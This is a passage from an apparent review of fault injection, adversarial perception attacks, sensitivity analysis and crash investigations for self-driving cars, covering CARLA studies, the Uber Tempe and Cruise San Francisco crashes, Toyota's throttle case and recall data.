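RobustE2E's closed-loop tests in CARLA used only ST-P3. A fixed noise pattern on the images lowered its average driving score from 88.2 to 29.5 over six runs and its route completion from 100% to 65%. Jiang and colleagues also made a small robot car veer off a miniature track with weaker noise, but they report no success rate. They conclude that complete driving systems amplify a model's weaknesses. But the robot car ran a different, much simpler network, and a driving score can't be compared directly with a planning error in metres.

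### Blur, interference and ghost objects

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two other end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, which use both cameras and lidar. It simulated three attacks on the cameras and left the lidar intact. The first imitates sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabilizer and blur the picture. The second imitates electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the picture. The third adds faint patterns that make object detectors register objects that aren't there.

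Each car drove a 1,130-metre route in CARLA at 20 frames per second, and the attacks affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle therefore scores 60.

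| Attack | Transfuser: every frame / 4th / 11th | Interfuser: every frame / 4th / 11th |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.1 / 18 / 36 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70 |
| Ghost objects, weaker | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60 | 70 / 70 / 42 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |
| Interference, low | 13 / 13 / 60 | 70 / 100 / 60 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42 / 70 |
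| Interference, high | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60 / 12.6 / 100 |

Constant blur was disastrous for both models, even with intact lidar. The other results are erratic. Strong interference in every fourth frame did Transfuser no harm, while the same interference in every eleventh frame led to a score of 21.6. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important at a critical moment.

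Chance probably explains much of it too. The paper gives one score per setting on a single route, and one collision is enough to lower a score from 100 to 60. Interfuser finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs but ran out of time in the run without an attack because it kept stopping unnecessarily. The results are good evidence that camera errors can cause crashes in these models, but not that one level of interference is worse than another.

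Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts the model's commands. The controller may also cause the unnecessary stops.

The team also trained a small network to recognize the attacks. It compares the images from three overlapping cameras with each other and with those from the previous frame, and each check takes 0.16 milliseconds. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the 1,780 samples without an attack are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At 20 checks per second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

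The perfect score also covers only the three attacks the team had trained the detector on, though the test used a different route. A general method for spotting unusual images, which had not been trained on these attacks, could separate only the blurred images from normal ones. Sahu and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who know about it, or connect it to a system that would bring the car to a safe stop.

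### When steering is the weak point

The closed-loop tests above add noise only to the images, so they can't rank the modules. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* (Dinashi, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, compares injection points in closed loop, but in a simpler, modular system. The attacked car, simulated in CARLA, uses one network to mark the lanes and a second to predict the steering angle from the camera image and the lane markings.

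Noise aimed at Dinashi's steering predictor quickly made the car fail, while noise aimed at the lane detector had to be much larger for a comparable effect. This seems to contradict RobustE2E's conclusion that perception is the most critical target, but the two results are compatible if the critical module is the one whose errors have the fewest independent checks after it. Dinashi's steering predictor also sees the camera image, so it can partly make up for lane detection errors, and nothing after it appears to correct a wrong steering angle. In UniAD, the planner depends on features from the earlier modules.

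In separate tests on recorded data, calculated noise increased the steering error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The steering predictor is therefore vulnerable mainly to malicious faults, at least when the errors are small. Training it on calculated noise made the car safer in closed-loop tests.

### Vision-language driving models

Some newer driving models combine images with language and can answer questions about a scene as well as plan a path. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models with simulated glare, fog, motion blur and partly covered lenses. One of them was Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, which was designed for driving and can also output trajectories.

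The corruptions hardly changed accuracy on questions from French driving theory tests. Alpamayo's fell from 45.5% to 44.3% at worst, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 questions. But all five models answered only 45% to 56% of these questions correctly with clean images, so their scores may have stayed stable partly because their answers depended little on the image. On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, Alpamayo's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 43.6% with a partly covered lens, and the accuracy of Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model, fell from 42.1% to 29.5% with glare.

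Glare also widened the gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed at about 92% while its accuracy dropped by almost a third. A driving system that used such a score to decide when to slow down would get no warning.

Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that highlights the parts of the image that seem relevant to the question. The method raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions by about 7 to 8 points under every condition, but lowered it by 1 to 4 points on questions about distance and direction. All of these tests measured Alpamayo's answers rather than its driving. It might miscount the pedestrians in a foggy scene and still plan a safe path, or plan a dangerous one despite counting correctly.

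## Perception and sensor errors varied several at a time

Mammen and colleagues tested glare, fog, blur and covered lenses separately, although a car can easily have a dirty lens in fog. Most injection studies also test one fault at a time. The Bayesian search in Apollo covered only single faults, and the Taylor score ranks network weights one by one. Such tests miss errors that are dangerous only in combination.

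*Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles* (Matos, 2025) shows how much the result of testing one fault at a time can depend on everything else working. The experiment ran Autoware in CARLA with lidar, satellite positioning and motion sensors but no camera. Each of the 50 runs had one persistent fault, which either cut off a sensor signal or made it very noisy. All ten runs with faulty satellite positioning ended safely, because Autoware located the car mainly by matching lidar points to a map. The car collided in all five runs in which the lidar signal was cut off.

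Satellite positioning was therefore unimportant only while the lidar worked and had something to match. Matos notes that positioning could matter more on an open highway. A mild lidar error combined with a positioning error might also be dangerous, but no run combined the two.

Testing every pair of these faults would be easy, because five signals with two fault types each give 40 pairs on different signals, or 200 runs at the five places where Matos started the faults. But the 41 fault types in the Apollo study form up to 820 pairs. At nine minutes per run, testing every pair in each of a single drive's 2,400 scenes would take about 34 years.

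### Dividing the variance among the inputs

Global sensitivity analysis varies many inputs together and then estimates how much each contributed to the outcome. A common way to do this is with Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. They divide up the variance of an outcome Y, which is the average squared distance of Y from its mean. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Fᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

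Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome when Xᵢ has a fixed value and all other inputs vary. If this average differs a lot between values of Xᵢ, the input has a large effect by itself. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Tᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every input except Xᵢ. It includes Xᵢ's own effect and all its interactions with other inputs, so Tᵢ − Fᵢ measures the interactions. This interpretation requires the inputs to vary independently.

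In an invented example, a car approaches a stationary lorry at 15 metres per second and would normally stop with 6 metres to spare. One error delays the camera images by 0.3 seconds, which uses up 4.5 metres of that margin. Another makes the lorry appear 4 metres farther away than it is. The car stops in time with either error alone, but with both it needs an extra 8.5 metres and hits the lorry.

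Let Y be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and suppose each error independently occurs in half of the runs.

1. A quarter of the runs end in a collision, so the variance of Y is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.
2. With the delay, the average of Y is 0.5. Without it, the average is 0. The variance of these two averages is 0.0625, so the first-order index of the delay is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or 1/3.
3. If we know that the lorry appears in the right place, no uncertainty about the outcome remains. If we know that it appears too far away, the delay determines the outcome, and the remaining variance is 0.25. The average of 0 and 0.25 is 0.125, so the total index of the delay is 0.125 / 0.1875, or 2/3.

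The misplaced lorry has the same two indices. The first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the remaining third is the interaction between the errors. Both total indices include this interaction, so they add up to more than 1.

The interaction matters more when the errors are rare. If each error occurs with probability p, its first-order index is p / (1 + p) and its total index is 1 / (1 + p). At p = 1%, these are about 0.01 and 0.99. A tester who calculated only first-order indices would conclude that neither error mattered much, although together they cause every collision.

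The result also depends on which outcome the tester measures. If Y is the distance left after stopping, with any shortfall counted as negative, the two errors add up. The delay then accounts for 56% of the variance and the misplaced lorry for 44%, with no interaction. The interaction arises from the threshold at zero metres, so an analysis of average distances would miss it.

A standard sampling method needs N × (n + 2) runs to estimate both indices for n inputs, where N is often a thousand or more. For 41 inputs and N = 1,000, that is 43,000 runs.

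### Stale data in a platoon

Holt and Calhoun combined fault injection with Sobol indices in *Stale Data Analysis in Intelligent Transportation Platooning Models*. They modelled a platoon, a column of vehicles that share data by radio and follow a leader at a set distance, here 20 metres. The platoon moved along a single line and had no cameras, neural networks or planner, so the model was far simpler than a self-driving system.

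The faults imitated lost radio messages or sensor readings. During a fault, a vehicle's controller kept using the last value it had received. In a platoon of four, Holt and Calhoun froze the first follower's speed reading for 10 seconds. The error in that vehicle's distance from the leader reached ten times the normal value. The vehicles behind it had smaller errors, and the whole platoon eventually returned to normal. The paper reports that stale data can cause collisions, but not how often.

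For the Sobol analysis, Holt and Calhoun used two vehicles and nine inputs. These were the leader's position, speed and acceleration; the follower's distance, speed, acceleration and throttle; and two "velocity ramps" that set the leader's speed. A program fitted a probability distribution to each input's values in fault-free runs and drew random samples from it. Holt and Calhoun do not give the number of samples. They estimated that analyzing the full model, with 21 parameters, would take weeks, while analyzing nine took several hours. They acknowledge that not all the indices had converged.

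Holt and Calhoun calculated the indices separately for seven outputs. Five outputs depended almost entirely on their own previous value, with a first-order index of 1. For the leader's acceleration, each ramp had an index of 0.45 and the previous acceleration had an index of 0.10. For the follower's throttle, the two ramps and the previous throttle each had an index of about a third. They therefore recommend protecting the ramps for these two outputs and the fed-back values for the other five.

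For every output, the first-order indices add up to 1, so the inputs do not interact. We would expect this, because each output in the model is a weighted sum of the inputs.

The ranking also misses the effect of the follower's speed on its distance from the leader. The index for speed is zero, yet freezing the speed reading in the injection test caused a very large distance error. The index is so low because it covers only one time step. The model's coefficient is 0.01, so a speed error of 5 metres per second changes the distance by 0.05 metres in one step. If a step is a hundredth of a second, as the coefficient suggests, the same error, left uncorrected, could change the distance by 50 metres over ten seconds. Calculating the indices for the smallest distance in a whole drive, with the length of the fault as an input, would have been a better test.

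Assuming that inputs are independent causes another problem. The two ramps have nearly opposite effects on the leader's acceleration, with coefficients of 0.51 and −0.50. If one fault raised both by the same amount, the effects would almost cancel out. Sampling them separately makes both look important, which would be misleading if the same fault usually affected both.

### Six kinds of perception error at a crossing

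In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) changed the information that perception passes to the control software. They call any false perception a hallucination, whatever caused it. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five vehicles that had the right of way. Its control software predicted when the crossing would be empty and adjusted the car's speed to arrive then.

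The team ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with one of six types of error. The simulations with errors covered 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and persistence, with about 50 runs each. The paper reports odds ratios instead of collision rates, where the odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision. The regression results imply a collision rate of about 1.3% without injected errors, and the approximate rates below are based on that figure.

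| Error | Odds ratio | Collision rate | Reduction in smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.20 | 6.3% | 1.42 m |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 | 6.0% | 1.85 m |
| The view is rotated | 2.52 | 3.2% | 1.72 m |
| A nonexistent vehicle appears | 2.23 | 2.8% | 1.60 m |
| The information is late | 1.81 | 2.3% | 1.11 m |
| All distances are wrong by the same percentage | 1.46 | 1.9% | 1.52 m |

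Wrong distances were the only error type without a statistically significant effect on collisions. This result is weak evidence that they are harmless, because the team ran only about 500 simulations with them and the true odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.68 to 2.74.

Effects varied widely within each error type. Rotating the view 25 degrees to the right gave an odds ratio of 7.23, or a collision rate of about 8.6%, while none of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. The other vehicles all came from the left, so the direction of an error matters as well as its size. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds raised the collision rate to about 3.8%.

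The rates also understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs. In half of the 200 combinations, the program injected an error either for the whole run or not at all. The probability of injection was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average only 18.2% of these runs had any error. Their overall collision rate was about 4.8%. If the runs without an error crashed at the normal rate of 1.3%, the runs with one must have crashed about 20% of the time. The sensitivity S is then about 0.19, instead of the 0.035 found by comparing the overall rate with the normal rate.

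The same calculation casts doubt on the distance results. The smallest distance in these runs fell by 1.73 metres on average. If 18.2% of the runs caused the whole reduction, each must have lost about 9.5 metres, but the normal smallest distance was only 8.62 metres. Something other than the injected errors must have differed between the two groups, perhaps a side effect of turning on the injection module. The reduction was also almost as large at an error probability of 1% as at 50%. The collision results look more trustworthy because the collision rate at 1% and 5% was close to normal.

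Nascimento and colleagues present leaving out the cause of an error as an advantage, because a test can then apply to any sensor or network, even one whose faults nobody has studied yet. This makes sense for comparing errors at the input to the control software. But a vehicle can be missing from that input because of dirt on a lens, a flipped bit or a poorly trained detector, and each needs a different remedy, so an engineer cannot tell from the results which part to protect.

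Testing errors without specifying their cause also leaves out which errors occur together. An overloaded processor could delay some images and lose others, and a knocked camera could rotate the view and leave a blind spot. The framework allows such combinations, but every run in the study had only one type of error, and the team left joint tests for later work.

How long an error lasts also depends on its cause. For intermittent errors, the program made a new random choice every 14.5 milliseconds. With a 10% probability of error, a missing vehicle would usually reappear in the next cycle, but a real detector can lose one for several seconds.

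### Generated tests on a hardware bench

Yuan and Kurdahi's dropped-frame results come from a hardware bench, *ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The bench can delay camera images, and a delay longer than the perception network can tolerate counts as a dropped frame. It can also flip bits in the processors and change the assumed position or angle of a camera.

Preparing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi used a language model to write them. Their system, FaultGene, takes an ordinary driving scenario written in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, and a description of the fault's type, timing and severity. It writes a new scenario that should reproduce the fault's effects while keeping the road, the vehicles and the intended manoeuvre.

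To train the language model, the team ran the model's early attempts at tests on the bench. A second model compared videos of these runs with videos of handmade tests, checking features such as obstacles and cut-ins. The program also checked that the fault had made driving worse and had not just caused a deadlock or stopped the test early. If a test failed either check, the language model received a description of the problem and tried again. The team fine-tuned the language model on 600 corrected scenarios and tested it on 200 new combinations of scenario and fault.

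The baseline was the language model's first attempt without this training. For a modular stack, 68% of the baseline tests compiled, and 81% of those ran to the end, so about 55% were usable. With FaultGene, 96% compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89% were usable. For PilotNet, an end-to-end network that steers from camera images, the usable share rose from about 53% to 85%. Similarity to the handmade tests roughly doubled for both systems, from about 0.44 to between 0.86 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

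The generated tests led to much the same conclusions as the handmade ones. Overtaking again suffered most from dropped frames. Bit flips in the control program did the most harm and those in perception the least, as in the earlier Autoware experiments. The agreement is partly due to the training, which rewarded similarity to handmade tests. The training also favoured tests in which the fault caused visible trouble, so the share of generated tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often a fault is dangerous.

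FaultGene comes closest to testing several faults at once when it injects one, three or five bit flips into the same program. Control programs deteriorated fastest as the number of flips increased. The bench can also drop frames and misalign cameras, but Yuan and Kurdahi report dropped frames and bit flips separately and give no results for misaligned cameras. The study therefore does not show whether any combination of these faults is worse than those faults on their own.

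Finding out would take four groups of runs for each pair of faults, with neither fault, each one alone, and both together. The interaction is

P(both) − P(first only) − P(second only) + P(neither)

where P is the probability that the car fails its task. If about 10% of runs fail in each group, measuring the interaction to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 550 runs per group, or 2,200 in all. At the 12 minutes per run that Yuan and Kurdahi assume, this is about 440 hours of bench time for a single pair.

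FaultGene shortens the time to prepare tests, not the time to run them. The team estimates that preparation takes 12 hours per fault type by hand and 10 minutes with FaultGene, which gives the advertised speed-up of 72 times. For 1,000 runs with 20 fault types, the estimated total time for preparing and running the tests falls from 440 hours to 203, a speed-up of 2.2 times. This estimate leaves out the work of building the handmade tests used in training.

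### Rare collisions

Even with enough runs, variance can be a poor guide to which errors cause collisions. Suppose a car usually has 8 metres to spare. Error A adds or removes 1 metre in every run, with equal probability. Error B does nothing in 999 runs out of 1,000 and removes 10 metres in the other. A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of about 0.1, so A accounts for 91% of the total. But A alone never leaves less than 7 metres, and B causes every collision. Variance also gives an extra metre of space the same weight as a lost one.

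One remedy is to calculate Sobol indices for the collision itself, as in the lorry example. B would then have an index of 1 and A would have 0. But the indices would still be shares of a total, so they would not measure how likely a collision is. In the lorry example, each error has a total index of 0.99 when collisions occur once in 10,000 runs, and a higher one when they are rarer. A tester therefore needs to report the collision probability as well.

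Another useful measure is the average of the worst outcomes, known in finance as expected shortfall. Error B lowers the average margin by only 0.01 metres, but it lowers the average for the worst 0.1% of runs from 7 metres to −2 metres. Unlike a collision count, this measure also reflects how far the car was from stopping in time. The drawback is that only ten of 10,000 runs contribute to the estimate.

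With importance sampling, testers need fewer runs because they inject rare errors more often than they really occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the delay and the misplaced lorry each occur independently in one real drive out of 1,000. If a tester injects each in half of 400 runs, about 100 runs have both errors and end in a collision. Each collision is given a weight of 0.001² / 0.25, or 0.000004, which is the probability of both errors occurring together on the road divided by their probability in the test. The estimated collision probability is then 100 × 0.000004 / 400, or one in a million drives. Without the extra injections, it would take about 100 million drives to see 100 such collisions.

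The estimate depends on the accuracy of the assumed error rates and, most of all, on the assumption that the two errors are independent. If an overloaded computer caused both errors, so that one misplaced lorry in ten came with a delay, the two would occur together in one drive out of 10,000. Collisions would then be a hundred times as frequent as estimated, even though neither error had become more common.

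## What recorded crashes show about component failures

Data on how often errors occur, and how often they occur together, have to come from vehicles in use. The most detailed public records are investigations of single crashes. Two of these, on the crashes of an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, describe how an error passed from one component to the next. Neither investigation identified a hardware failure.

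### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running version 2018.071.3p1 of Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified her from moment to moment.

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It changed its classification repeatedly over the next four seconds, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

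These misclassifications led the software to predict the wrong path because of two rules. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions and treated her as stationary. If it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a few tenths of a second, it assumed she would follow her lane, which was next to the Volvo's. In both cases, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, but it could have predicted her path from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

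The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, because the design ruled out maximum braking when this could only make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

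The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of earlier braking. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 and removed the one-second delay. The table assumes that the car brakes as hard as these limits allow and that the brakes respond immediately.

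| Braking begins | Distance left | Impact speed, old build-up limit | Impact speed, new build-up limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s before impact | 48 m | Car stops in time | Car stops in time |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | 30 mph | 15 mph |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | 35 mph | 23 mph |
| 0.2 s | 3.5 m | 40 mph | 39 mph |

The one-second delay therefore made little difference under the old limit, since braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. The wrong path prediction mattered more, because the car still had just enough room to stop 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

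Two safeguards were also missing. Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere and partly because the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both systems. The operator, the second safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

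These failures were not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk. The emergency brakes were off in every autonomous drive, and the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars.

The crash is consistent with the simulated attacks on Apollo, in which perception errors became dangerous when they lasted a second or more and a pedestrian was in the way. But those experiments did not cover another weakness in Uber's software, which discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class. Even a one-frame classification error could therefore affect later frames. Injecting a single wrong class and watching the predicted path would have exposed this.

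### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, analysed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) released in redacted form. It describes the second movement as follows:

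1. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that supported tracking could see only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software's estimate of her position was therefore wrong.
2. The collision detection system used this estimate to work out where the impact had occurred, and judged it to be on the side of the car instead of the front.
3. A side impact called for a less severe response, so the car chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
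4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software reject that position.
5. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off and reached 7.7 miles per hour.
6. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion, and the wheel-speed sensors registered a mismatch. The software entered a degraded mode and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the first impact.

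Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but by its account, correcting either one should have kept the car where it was. If the software had identified the impact as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop, and a correct map would have shown that the car had nowhere further to go. The dragging required both errors, so tests that injected one error at a time might not have shown either to be dangerous.

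The software also kept losing and regaining the pedestrian's classification, as Uber's had. This did not affect the choice of stopping manoeuvre, because Cruise's collision system treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The error in her estimated position did affect it. The same kind of perception error can therefore be critical in one system and harmless in another, depending on how the next component uses the perception output.

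Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) therefore looks beyond implementation defects to functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but cannot handle the situation. Under the broader definition of fault used in fault-injection research, a collision detector that relies on a track it can easily lose has a design fault.

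In Koopman's view, the most important missing safeguard was a requirement that the car wait for approval from remote staff before moving again, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit. Remote staff connected within about 5 seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. A check for wheel problems, not for people, finally stopped the car. Without it, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 30 metres.

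Koopman and Exponent disagree more about the first impact. Exponent says the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the car did. But Exponent also calculates that the last moment for braking was 0.78 seconds before the car's impact, just after she landed in the lane. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. A system that reacted only to her landing would have had no margin for delay, but one that started braking when the Nissan hit her would have done so about two seconds before the last moment.

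The car didn't do this because its planner checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. An experiment that only corrupts the values passed between modules would be unlikely to find this gap, because the car already had the necessary information.

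### Did a bit flip make Toyotas accelerate?

The best-known claim that a flipped bit caused road deaths concerns ordinary cars. After many complaints that Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to examine Toyota's electronic throttle control. NASA's 2011 report, which focused on the 2005 Camry, found no electronic cause for throttle openings large enough to produce such incidents.

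NHTSA concluded that the known defects were sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped pedals. It also thought many drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. But NASA cautioned that the system was too complex to prove that its electronics could not cause unintended acceleration.

*Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case, concerned a 2007 crash that injured the driver of a 2005 Camry and killed her passenger. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs who had studied Toyota's source code, testified that one flipped bit could stop a program that set the throttle angle and ran several of the safeguards, which could leave the throttle open. The main processor's working memory had no error correction, although NASA had believed it did. When testers stopped the program by flipping bits in running Camrys, the remaining safeguards did not always close the throttle promptly.

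In October 2013, the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

Barr's evidence weakens NASA's result, since an analysis that assumes memory is protected will underestimate the danger of bit flips. It is also good evidence that the sensitivity S was high for at least one fault site. But it doesn't show that a bit flipped in the Bookout car. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so such a fault could have left no trace. The civil jury had to decide which explanation was more likely than not, but did not have to identify a particular bit.

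The injection tests also did not measure how often such bit flips occur in Camrys. There is good evidence that a bit flip could have caused a Toyota to accelerate, but no one has proven that one did.

### Causes in field records

Studies of many incidents give a broader picture but less detail about each one. The main early study, by Banerjee and colleagues in 2018, used reports that companies testing in California had to file. The reports covered 144 cars, about 1.1 million miles, 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, in which the software or the safety driver ended autonomous driving. That is about one disengagement every 210 miles and one accident every 27,000 miles. Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning parts of the system.

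Jha's *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* summarizes the same study in a slide. For Waymo, the causes were divided equally among hardware and software, the environment, and machine learning. Waymo's cars may have failed in different ways from the other companies' cars, or Waymo may have described its failures differently. The companies wrote the descriptions themselves, so one could call a late reaction a perception problem while another called it a planning problem.

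The slide also lists self-driving cars as 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. That range is too wide to be much use for estimating any one system's performance, and the test cars are now about a decade old.

Crash counts may not show whether a component failure contributed to a crash. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. Some of those rear-end crashes could have followed unnecessary braking, which would be a component failure in the Uber car, but the totals don't separate them from crashes caused by an inattentive driver behind.

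Recalls are more specific because the manufacturer has to describe a defect. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* covers 950 units and identifies the collision detection subsystem as what determined the response after a crash. NHTSA's acknowledgement lists the recall under a component category that amounts to "self-driving software". A researcher who counted only these categories could not tell a tracking error from a map error or a planning bug.

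Another Cruise recall, from 2023, followed a collision with an articulated bus. The bus's rear section hid the front section from the car's sensors, and the software kept predicting the bus's movement from what it expected the front section to do. Cruise traced the problem to a software release of 12 January 2023, 70 days before the fault's first known crash on 23 March. Cruise itself determined that the scenario would not recur after an update.

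Recalls from 2025 describe similar problems. In May, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because the vehicles could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after one of its robotaxis wrongly predicted the movement of a car in Las Vegas. Like the Cruise cases, these recalls describe failures to handle a situation rather than broken parts. Hardware errors could still contribute to crashes and go unnoticed, because an investigator who finds a plausible software explanation has little reason to look for a flipped bit.

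First reports can also be wrong. A few hours after the San Francisco crash, Cruise staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise released with Exponent's, found that the communications team did not yet know about the dragging. Company leaders knew by the morning, but Cruise continued to give the media an incomplete account. The later reports have limits too. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and could not guarantee that they were complete. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions (Smith, 2024).

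### Replaying a crash with one part corrected

A more direct way to identify the responsible component is to reproduce the crash in a simulator and correct one module's output, which is the reverse of fault injection. For example, if the car stops when the planner receives the pedestrian's true position in every frame, the position error was necessary for the crash.

Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the Tempe crash. It told the NTSB that the new version would have recognized the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. But this version kept the tracking history, changed the emergency braking and included other updates, so the test cannot show which change made the difference. A better test would have restored only the tracking history in one run and corrected only the pedestrian's classification in another.

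Even tests of this kind can miss causes. If a crash requires two errors, as the dragging in San Francisco apparently did, correcting either one prevents it, and the test identifies both as causes. But if either error would have been enough by itself, the crash still happens when only one is corrected, so neither appears to be a cause. Testing corrections in pairs would solve this problem.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for an accident's cause. The tool changes the simulated scene to find the object that triggers the accident, and compares runs to narrow the search to one module. It then changes that module's settings to find which one is responsible. One example is a Tesla that braked hard because it recognized a stop sign on a roadside billboard. Removing the billboard from a simulation of this scene would identify it as the trigger, and changing how the software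 accepts signs might then prevent the braking. The paper studies 12 categories of accident. Because the tool looks for bad settings, it is less suited to finding other faults, such as a flipped bit or a missing rule.

*ACAV* (2024) analyzes recordings without correcting and rerunning them. It first uses the messages exchanged between modules to discard frames unrelated to the accident. It then applies safety rules to find the critical frames, and uses a graph of positions along the road over time to trace the events that led to the accident.

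The tool identified causal events in 103 of 110 accident recordings from Apollo, or 94%. This figure counts every explanation the tool found, whether or not it was right. A second test used 1,206 accident recordings from systems with injected faults, where the true cause was known. The tool was correct for about 96% of the accidents caused by prediction errors and 86% of those caused by planning errors.

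Fault injection thus lets researchers check a tool's answer against a known cause, which real crashes don't. But the accidents were simulated, and the researchers chose which kinds of fault to inject. A tool could do well on these and still miss a fault like the mislabelled lane edge in Cruise's map.

### Failure rates from the road

Field records are the only direct source for how often a part fails and how much time cars spend in each driving state, two of the three quantities in the formula for accidental risk. In a 2022 recall, for example, Cruise reported that a safety feature had made a car brake hard midway through a left turn across oncoming traffic, as another vehicle approached well above the speed limit. The company knew of one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of this type.

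The rate is about 8 per million turns, but it is based on a single event, so the 95% confidence range is roughly 0.2 to 45 per million. It also depends on both the software's behaviour and how often other drivers speed. If Cruise had moved its cars to a city with twice as many speeding drivers, the rate might have doubled without any change in the software. An injection study could separate the two factors by simulating the speeding vehicle in every run.

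Simulation is also the only safe way to study a dangerous fault that has not yet happened on the road, but it shows only how the car would respond, not how often the fault would occur.

Some failure records stay useful longer than others. The error rate of a type of memory chip should still apply after a software update if the hardware and operating conditions stay the same, but the rate of a software failure may not. The code that caused Cruise's bus collision was only ten weeks old, so years of safe driving with earlier versions would have provided little evidence about that fault.

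## Detecting faults while driving and recovering from them

Tests and field records will not reveal every fault in advance, so a self-driving car also needs checks that run while it drives, called detectors or monitors. When one raises an alarm, a backup system or a driver has to bring the car to safety.

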